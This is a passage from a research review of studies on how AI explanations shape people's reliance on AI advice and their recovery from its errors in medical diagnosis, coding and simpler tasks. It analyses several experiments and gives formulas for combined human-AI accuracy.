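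The experiment tests whether people detect errors, but with only three possible diagnoses, it doesn't test how they cope with a large label set. Its figures also compare accurate models with biased ones, rather than right predictions with wrong ones, so they are only a rough guide to how well people recover from errors.

### Marked regions or an example X-ray

Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) tested whether the type of explanation matters. They recruited 132 radiologists and 88 internal or emergency medicine physicians, most of them still in training. Each physician read eight chest X-rays, looking at each before seeing advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, chosen at random.

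Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison. Radiologists on the research team prepared both kinds of explanation, so these were probably clearer than a real system's. Physicians could accept the suggested diagnosis, edit it or write their own.

| | Boxes | Example X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians right when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
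| Physicians right when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on right advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Boxes significantly increased accuracy when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the difference was small and not significant, and with about 200 answers per group, its margin of error is roughly eight points. If both differences are taken at face value, boxes would improve overall accuracy for any system that is right more than a quarter of the time.

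The second row of the table directly measures error recovery, which was low with both types of explanation. But no group saw the advice without an explanation, and physicians didn't record a diagnosis before seeing it. Some would have been wrong anyway. When the AI correctly diagnosed a patient's broken rib, only 64% of physicians shown boxes and 46% of those shown an example X-ray gave the right diagnosis.

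Prinster and colleagues also measured how quickly physicians agreed or disagreed with the advice. They call this "simple trust", but it is a form of reliance as this report uses the term. Boxes made physicians agree faster with both right and wrong advice. One likely reason is that a box directs the eye to one spot, while an example X-ray requires comparing two whole images. This makes a box faster to check, but it also lets physicians skip the rest of the X-ray.

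Physicians' ratings of how useful the advice was did not differ significantly between the two types of explanation. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* that the format influenced physicians largely without their knowledge. If a hospital chose between these displays by asking its doctors, it could therefore miss the difference in accuracy.

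Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several formats for written explanations in radiology in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of the study, physicians did best with step-by-step reasoning and also relied on the model more appropriately. A differential diagnosis, which doctors commonly use to list possible conditions, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

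In the bird experiment, by contrast, photos of rival species helped people catch errors. Perhaps people could compare the photos with the bird, while a familiar list of conditions made it seem that the alternatives had already been considered.

An explanation may also expose some errors but not others. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists discussed three types of explanation for a system that judges how far a cancer has spread. One type helped them check individual lesions but not the reasoning from lesions to stage. Another followed clinical reasoning more closely, and the radiologists trusted it most, but it took more mental effort to use.

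### Over a hundred skin conditions

Tools for diagnosing skin conditions have label sets closer in size to the large ones discussed earlier. In *Development and Assessment of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Skin Condition Diagnosis* (Jain, Way and colleagues, 2021), 20 primary care physicians and 20 nurse practitioners tested an early Google tool in 2020. Each clinician reviewed 1,048 past cases covering 120 conditions, alternating between batches of 50 with the tool and 50 without it.

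With the tool, the physicians' agreement with a panel of dermatologists rose from 48% to 58% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 8 to 11 points), and the nurse practitioners' rose from 46% to 58% (10 to 14 points). The median review also took 5 seconds longer for physicians and 7 seconds longer for nurse practitioners.

A more recent model, PanDerm, produced a gain of similar size. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 37 readers, from trainees to specialists, each listed their top three diagnoses for up to 50 cases drawn from 128 conditions. The correct condition was on the list 54% of the time without the model and 63.4% with it. Readers also became more confident.

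Both studies compared a tool with no tool, so they can't show what an explanation adds. The advice may also have led users to change some right answers to wrong ones, even though they improved on average.

### An agent that looks up the literature

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, examined both corrections and harmful changes when they tested an AI agent called PULSE on 82 difficult cases of hormonal and related disorders. The label set was very large because the physicians and the agent could name any disease. Across the 82 cases, PULSE named 270 different diseases, while the physicians averaged between 148 and 209, depending on their seniority.

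PULSE works in five steps:

1. A language model proposes a list of diagnoses for the case, and repeats this eight times to get a varied set.
2. It merges different names for the same disease and keeps the ten strongest candidates.
3. It searches PubMed, a database of medical research, and retrieves up to 20 abstracts for each candidate.
4. It summarizes the findings that bear on this patient.
5. It uses the case, the candidates and the summary to choose a main diagnosis and rank the alternatives.

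The retrieved evidence is an input to the final decision, as in the newer tariff systems, and is not added afterward. But an abstract describes a disease, not the patient, so the physician still has to judge whether it applies.

Each participant gave one main diagnosis and three alternatives. Another language model, GPT-5.1, judged whether these matched the correct disease.

| Without AI help | Main diagnosis right | Correct disease among the four |
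|---|---|---|
| PULSE alone | 57.3% | 79.3% |
| One senior specialist | 65.9% | 82.9% |
| Junior specialists | 34.6% | 57.6% |
| Residents (doctors in training) | 23.4% | 30.7% |

Huang and colleagues divided the diseases into three tiers by how common they are, the rarest affecting fewer than one person in 100,000. The junior specialists' odds of a correct diagnosis fell by 31% with each step toward rarer diseases. PULSE's odds fell by 22% per step, a decline that was not statistically significant, and Huang and colleagues describe its performance as stable.

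That description may be too generous, because the study was much less able to detect a decline in PULSE, which answered each case once, than in junior specialists, whose figure pools answers from five people. The two estimated declines are fairly close. PULSE's clearer advantage is its higher starting accuracy.

PULSE's advice still helped with the rarest diseases. The five junior specialists were right in only 25.6% of these cases unaided, and their individual accuracies varied widely. After they reviewed PULSE's output, all five had accuracies between 46.7% and 50.0%. The improvement is encouraging because searching the literature may be one way to make up for missing training examples for rare labels. But such similar final scores also suggest that the specialists were mostly adopting PULSE's answers.

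### Advice during or after the physician's own reasoning

Those five specialists diagnosed each case alone, then saw PULSE's output and could revise their answer. Another three junior specialists and three residents saw the output with the case from the start. Accuracy was similar either way. The specialists who saw the output afterward got the main diagnosis right in 47.6–56.1% of cases, and those who had it from the start did so in 45.1–59.8%. The three residents scored between 48.8% and 62.2%.

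The two groups relied on PULSE very differently, however. Its main diagnosis was right in 47 cases and wrong in 35. The percentages that Huang and colleagues report convert into these ranges for individual physicians:

| | Advice after own diagnosis (5 people) | Advice from the start (6 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right when PULSE was right | 37–43 of 47 cases | 27–41 of 47 cases |
| Physician right when PULSE was wrong | 0–3 of 35 cases | 3–14 of 35 cases |

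Error recovery was between 0% and 9% for physicians who saw the advice after committing to an answer, and between 9% and 40% for those who had it from the start, though the latter also missed more of PULSE's correct diagnoses. The physicians who answered first ended up closer to PULSE, although one might expect them to be more independent. Perhaps a physician who is unsure of a difficult diagnosis readily gives it up for one that comes with references, while a physician who has the advice from the start treats it as one more piece of information.

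The comparison is between different people, and there were only 11 of them, so individual habits could also explain the difference.

The advice certainly turned some right answers wrong. Huang and colleagues describe such changes as rare, but their other figures suggest they may not have been. The five specialists who diagnosed before seeing the advice started with an average of about 28 right answers and 54 wrong ones, then corrected between 35% and 47% of the wrong ones. At the middle of that range, each would have gained 22 right answers, for a total of 50, but they finished with only 39 to 46. This implies that each specialist gave up roughly eight right answers, though the published ranges are wide enough that the average could be anywhere from one to 15.

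PULSE's mistakes were often plausible. It tended to choose a rarer or more complicated disease than the evidence justified. For example, it labeled a case of familial hypercholesterolemia, an inherited form of high cholesterol, as the more severe "homozygous" form. The two labels are neighbors, and most of the evidence for one would also support the other. PULSE also tended to diagnose cancer when a case contained an alarming sign, and could attribute high blood calcium to cancer when the cause was the patient's long immobility.

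On the other hand, PULSE found diseases that residents had not listed, such as Liddle syndrome, a rare inherited cause of high blood pressure. Physicians can't correct a diagnosis to a disease they haven't thought of, so this help matters more as the label set grows. The study can't show whether the cited evidence contributed to this help, because no group saw PULSE's diagnoses alone.

### Explained advice as a final check

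The sleep study by Kraft and colleagues varied the timing of advice and whether it came with explanations. Eight professional scorers looked for arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings of brain activity and other signals. The task has no large label set, since scorers only mark where each arousal occurs. But a recording lasts for hours, so finding the evidence takes time, as it does in a long patient record.

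The scorers worked without AI, with the AI's marks alone, or with marks and explanations. The explanations showed which signals had most influenced the model around each suspected arousal. The system also displayed confidence scores and the threshold above which the model reported an event. Scorers used the AI either from the start or as a final check.

Scorers with AI help were significantly more accurate than those without it. Scorers did best when they used explained AI advice as a final check, which improved the median score for finding individual arousals by about 30% over AI help without explanations. This is one of the few positive results for explanations among working specialists.

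Part of the reason may be that Kraft and colleagues had tuned the model to miss as few arousals as possible, even though this meant more false alarms, and expected the scorers to remove these. An explanation can help scorers do that because it directs them to a particular stretch of the recording that they can inspect. A physician reviewing PULSE's diagnosis has a harder job, because there may be no single passage in the case or the literature that settles the question. This difference could explain why late advice worked well in the sleep study, while physicians using PULSE were almost unable to recover from its errors.

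The 30% figure should also be read with some caution. Scorers often disagree about arousals, and the comparison used the same clinical standard that Kraft and colleagues had trained the model on. A scorer who followed the model would therefore tend to do well even where other experts might disagree. The confidence scores may have contributed as much as the marked signals, and eight people is a small sample.

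The explanations and the final check both took extra time. Most scorers preferred help from the start, which was faster than the final check but gave worse results. Seven of the eight said they would use the system with minor changes or none.

### Experienced clinicians and trainees

When the advice is correct, explanations seem to help experienced clinicians less. Kraft and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. That study used only correct advice, so it could not show whether experienced clinicians catch more errors.

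The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* reports a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first unaided, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the heatmap added. The gain from the prediction was significant, but the further 0.8 points from the heatmap were not.

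Prinster and colleagues found that when the AI's advice was right, physicians who were not radiologists did better with boxes than with example X-rays only if the AI's stated confidence was high, while radiologists did so only if it was low. They suggest that high confidence and a marked region together easily persuade non-radiologists, and that radiologists are especially skeptical of an example X-ray when the AI's confidence is low.

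Radiologists' ratings of usefulness also differed more between right and wrong advice than other physicians' did. Radiologists could apparently tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but that doesn't mean they rejected the wrong advice and found the right diagnosis.

Trainees can gain the most from a strong model, whether or not they can judge its reasons. The three residents who used PULSE were right about twice as often as residents who worked alone. But a resident who copied all of PULSE's main diagnoses would have scored 57.3%, about as well as they did. Two of the three could therefore have earned their scores by following PULSE, by using good judgment, or by doing both.

 

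Hospitals cannot tell whether clinicians will rely on AI advice just by asking how skeptical they are. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2021 study, also by Gaube and colleagues, in which clinicians could express doubts about the advice and still rely on it in practice.

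## When explanations expose mistakes, and when they only persuade

Few of the studies with coders or clinicians varied only the explanation. Researchers can do this more easily with simpler tasks, because they can recruit hundreds of people and know the right answer to every item. These tasks have two to eight possible answers, so they can't show how a person finds one code among thousands. But they help explain why people given an explanation notice an error in one task and accept one in another.

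### More agreement, whether the advice is right or wrong

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compares eight earlier studies in which people became more accurate with an AI that explained its answers. In each study, the AI was better at the task than the people it helped. In one, people identified deceptive hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with the AI, which scored 87.0% by itself. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even an explanation that doesn't help them judge whether a particular answer is right.

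To remove this advantage, the researchers selected items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers and kept about 100 for each version of the display. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, a task the AI got right 84% of the time. Others answered LSAT questions, which the AI got right 65% of the time. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence score. Some also saw influential words highlighted in the review, or a short argument for the AI's answer to the LSAT question. For reviews, the researchers paid a bonus for scores above 90%, which nobody could earn by copying the AI.

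On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% accurate when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% accurate when they also saw highlights. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the answer and confidence score alone on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly canceled out.

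Highlights that a researcher picked by hand did not significantly improve accuracy either, but people liked them. For beer reviews, 70% of those who saw these highlights found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence score.

Bansal and colleagues also tested a display that marked the best evidence for both the AI's answer and the opposite one when the AI's confidence was low. As the researchers had hoped, people agreed with the AI less often on those items. But people who doubted the AI still had to solve the item themselves, and overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

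The exception was book reviews, where highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognize the AI's mistakes on this task without help, and the software told them after each review whether their answer was right. The researchers suggest that people saw clear mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. Coders have less chance to learn this if they hear about an error only when an auditor finds it.

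### Rationales that cover every option

Explanations did much better on LSAT questions in the study by Cohen and colleagues described earlier. Each student saw ChatGPT-5's answers to ten questions, which the researchers chose so that six answers were right and four were wrong. The model's accuracy, p in the team accuracy formula, was therefore 0.6.

| Help | Agreement with right answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
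|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

For the last row, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725, which matches the reported accuracy. ChatGPT-5's rationales raised accuracy by 24 percentage points compared with showing the answer alone. About 16 of those points came from students agreeing with right answers more often, and 8 came from students correcting wrong ones more often.

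The 20 students in this group still failed to correct most of the wrong answers they saw (42 of 80 in total). At these rates, students would do better to copy every answer unless the model was right less than about 81% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues adapted the expert rationales for right answers from a test-preparation book and wrote their own supporting argument for each wrong option. A student who saw a wrong prediction with one of these rationales was therefore reading an argument written to support the wrong answer.

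ChatGPT-5 was instead told to write a sentence or two on every option, describing its content and how it related to the question. Students could then compare the model's choice with the other options, much like the people who saw photos of several bird species. This comparison may be why these rationales exposed more errors, but Cohen and colleagues did not test its effect separately from that of the rationales' wording or quality.

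The study was also small. The paper gives the same test statistic for error recovery as for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error. Still, a gap between 38 and 22 corrections out of 80 would rarely arise by chance if each student's answers are independent.

The same researchers found no such benefit with visual pattern puzzles. They divided 100 students into five groups and again showed them predictions that were right 60% of the time. Students who saw written rationales agreed with 84.2% of the right predictions but recovered from 16.2% of the wrong ones. For students who saw the probability of each answer, the rates were 75.8% and 37.5%. These differences were not statistically significant. The two groups also saw predictions from different models, so some errors may have been easier to spot.

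One likely reason for the low error recovery is that students had to translate a verbal description back into shapes before they could check it. They also had little ability to solve the puzzles on their own, since students without AI solved only 24.6% of them.

### Two assessments that agree

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations with 240 people who knew something about used cars but did not sell them for a living. Each person judged whether the prices in 16 real listings were reasonable or too high. An AI gave overall advice, which was right for 75% of the listings.

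Half the participants also saw two assessments, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the technical details. Within each half, some people saw written explanations and others did not.

| Display | Agreement with right advice | Correction of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Without separate assessments | 69.8% | 41.9% |
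| With separate assessments | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations significantly increased agreement with right advice. People corrected wrong advice slightly less often, but this drop was not significant, though the study could not rule out a larger one. Overall accuracy rose by 2.9 points because people agreed more often with an AI that was right three times out of four. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Even the most accurate group, at 66.9%, would have done better by accepting all the advice.

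People corrected wrong advice significantly less often when they saw the separate assessments. They followed the overall advice more when the two assessments agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or not. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made no difference to what people did.

Several highlights for one medical code could mislead a coder in a similar way. If a doctor copies "hypertension" from an old note into three later ones, the display may show four highlights that all depend on the original entry.

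### Reading the explanation instead of the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers eight factual claims to assess. A language model judged each claim true or false, and half its verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants could open two documents the model had used, then choose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

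Overall, people used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. Neither kind of explanation changed these rates significantly, though people who saw reasons for the verdict used slightly more of both the right and wrong verdicts than people who saw no explanation.

The explanations led people to read less. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Some people evidently relied on the explanation instead of reading some of the documents. This did no measurable harm here, perhaps because nearly everyone still opened at least one document.

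The documents were also easy to reach because they opened in the same window. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. A coding tool should therefore open the record at the highlighted passage, so that the coder doesn't have to search for it.

Participants in this experiment only had to ask for more research to reject a wrong verdict, which is easier than correcting a wrong code. The 64% of wrong verdicts they did not use therefore can't count as error recovery.

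A study of computer code makes the difference between trust and reliance especially clear. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine proposed changes to a program. They used three versions of an AI reviewer:

| Version | Trust (out of 5) | Agreement with the AI |
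|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| Recommendation and comments | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| Recommendation, comments and explained highlights | 3.99 | 77.5% |

People trusted the fullest version most but agreed most often with the middle one. The only clearly significant differences were in trust between the fullest and barest versions and in agreement between the middle and barest ones. An error in the random assignment also caused certain code changes to appear more often with some versions than with others.

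Participants wrote that they doubted or disagreed with the AI's reasoning only when using the fullest version. More detail may have given them more to question. But every recommendation matched the decision the program's maintainers had made, so acting on these doubts could only lower a participant's score. The study couldn't test whether the same doubts would help people catch a wrong recommendation.

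The form of the explanation also affected reliance in the tutoring study described earlier, where written rationales increased over-reliance and highlights had no significant effect. When Chen and colleagues showed both together, lay people made errors on 83.9% of the items the AI had mislabeled, their highest error rate with any display. Tutors made errors on 71.8%, slightly fewer than with rationales alone.

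Neither group reached the 80% accuracy it would have had by accepting every label. By design, the AI's first five labels with each display were always right, which may have encouraged participants to rely on it.

### Whether the user can verify the answer

Fok and Weld's verification account, introduced earlier with the maze example, fits several of these results. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. A student can check a claim about an LSAT argument by rereading the argument, but a description of a visual pattern is harder to check, and a remark that a car looks well kept doesn't show what the car is worth.

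In the beer reviews, anyone can check that a highlighted sentence is positive, but this doesn't prove that the whole review is positive. If the review ends with a complaint, the highlighted sentence can be real praise and still support the wrong answer.

If this account is right, the effect of a highlight in large label sets will vary from code to code. Highlights should expose errors when one phrase is enough to show whether a code is correct. If the model suggests chronic heart failure and highlights "acute systolic heart failure", the coder can see the mistake at once.

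Highlights should help much less when the coder has to weigh the whole record, for example to decide which condition was the main reason for a hospital stay. A highlight on "pneumonia" can show that the patient had pneumonia, but not that it was the main reason for admission. Quoted customs rules have the same limit, as the 3D-printer filament example showed.

### The price of checking

People also need a reason to check an explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people are more likely to use an explanation when checking it takes little effort compared with doing the task. They report that explanations can reduce over-reliance without any measure that forces people to think.

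This may be why highlights did little in the tutoring study. Participants judged short messages of praise that took only a few seconds to read, so highlights saved them almost no effort. If so, highlights should reduce over-reliance more in long patient records, where they save far more reading.

But a coder can save even more time by accepting the code without checking anything. In the earlier estimate of checking time, reading and judging a highlight took 27 seconds. If 30% of suggested codes are wrong, a coder who checks every highlight spends about 90 seconds for each wrong code encountered. If only 5% are wrong, that rises to nine minutes.

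Rare codes are probably worth checking for longer, because the model makes more mistakes on them. But coders can do this only if they know which codes the model often gets wrong. A display that marked rare codes, or gave a reliable confidence score for each code, could help them decide which ones to check more carefully.

### People and models together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of individual scores. A value of 0.5 means that one average is half a standard deviation above the other.

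On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination tended to do better than both when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI when the AI was better.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same researchers' earlier analysis for generative AI. They used AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but again worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments did not test the AI by itself.

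In the 2026 analysis, AI help improved people's performance over working alone by a larger margin when the AI explained its output (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in many other ways. Persuasion could also produce this result, because people who more often follow an AI that is more accurate than they are will improve whether or not they understand its reasons. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier pooled analysis that compared predictions with and without explanations and found no benefit from adding them.

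Crowdworkers also gained less from AI than other participants did, so experiments with crowdworkers may understate how much AI help would benefit a professional. This finding is about AI help in general, not explanations in particular.

### When overruling the model pays

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out the conditions under which a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. Suppose the person's final answer always matches either their own first answer or the AI's. Two things must then be true:

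- When the person overrules the AI, the AI is wrong more often than it is right.
- When the person gives way to the AI, the person's first answer is wrong more often than it is right.

The first condition follows from simple bookkeeping. Whenever the person accepts the AI's answer, the team is exactly as accurate as the AI. Only the other cases can make a difference, so:

team accuracy = AI accuracy + errors corrected − right answers overruled

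All four terms are shares of all items. In the used-car experiment, people corrected the AI on 9.7% of listings and wrongly overruled it on 20.8%, so their accuracy was 75 + 9.7 − 20.8 = 63.9%. The students with ChatGPT-5's rationales corrected the AI on 19% of items and wrongly overruled it on 6.5%, so their accuracy was 60 + 19 − 6.5 = 72.5%.

Campagner and colleagues assume only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects the wrong one automatically picks the right one. With thousands of labels, a coder who rejects a wrong code must still find the right one, so only the errors the coder corrects can make up for the right codes the coder overrules.

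When a model is very accurate, a coder who overrules even a few of its correct codes can cancel out the benefit of fixing its errors. Suppose the model is right on 95 of 100 codes, and the coder fixes 40% of its errors. The coder gains two codes, so to come out ahead they must overrule fewer than two of the 95 correct ones, which means accepting about 98% of them. Even the physicians who saw boxes on chest X-rays were right in only 92.8% of the cases where the advice was right.

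A coder can question more of the model's suggestions when the codes are rare. If the model is right on 60 of 100 rare codes and the coder again fixes 40% of its errors, the coder gains 16 correct codes and could wrongly overrule up to 15 others while still improving accuracy. The conditions therefore imply that human review will improve accuracy most where the model is weak, provided that the coder can find the right rare code. As before, this covers only the suggested codes.

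### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some designs use cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept the model's answer, for instance by asking them to give their own first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that this reduced over-reliance more than showing explanations did, but people liked and trusted the system somewhat less. People who enjoy mental effort benefited most.

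Campagner and colleagues reanalyzed seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts and cover the cases in which either the clinician's first diagnosis or the AI's answer was right, but not both.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice |
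|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

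In the last three studies, clinicians with AI did better than either the AI alone or clinicians without it. In the first four, AI improved clinicians' accuracy, but they still did worse than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call the latter result a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less likely to correct its errors.

The counts from those four studies, however, suggest that clinicians lost more by ignoring good advice than by giving in to bad advice. They kept a right answer against wrong advice at least 85% of the time, but switched from a wrong answer to follow right advice at most 41% of the time.

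This fits the idea that deciding before seeing the advice protects people from relying on it too much, but it also suggests that they then rely on it too little. The evidence is indirect, because none of the seven studies had a comparison group that saw the advice from the start. The reanalysis also doesn't separate advice with explanations from advice without them.

The specialists who used PULSE, the AI agent for hormonal disorders, also diagnosed each case before they saw its advice, but they recovered from almost none of its errors. One possible reason is that their first answers were right only about a third of the time. The clinicians in the table were right between 59% and 83% of the time, so they had more reason to stand by their answers.

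Confidence also mattered in the staged experiment with visual puzzles. When the AI's answer conflicted with their own, students who had been least confident switched to it 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who had been most confident. Cohen and colleagues point out that resisting the AI's answer helps when that answer is wrong but does harm when it is right.

These results suggest that, for large label sets, deciding first will help most with familiar labels, because a coder facing a rare disease may have no firm answer to compare with the model's suggestion.

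Deciding first also loses much of the time that suggestions could save, because the coder has to read and code the record before seeing them. A hospital could save more of that time by asking for a first answer only on the most important codes, such as the main diagnosis. For the rest, coders would still depend on the evidence beside each suggestion.
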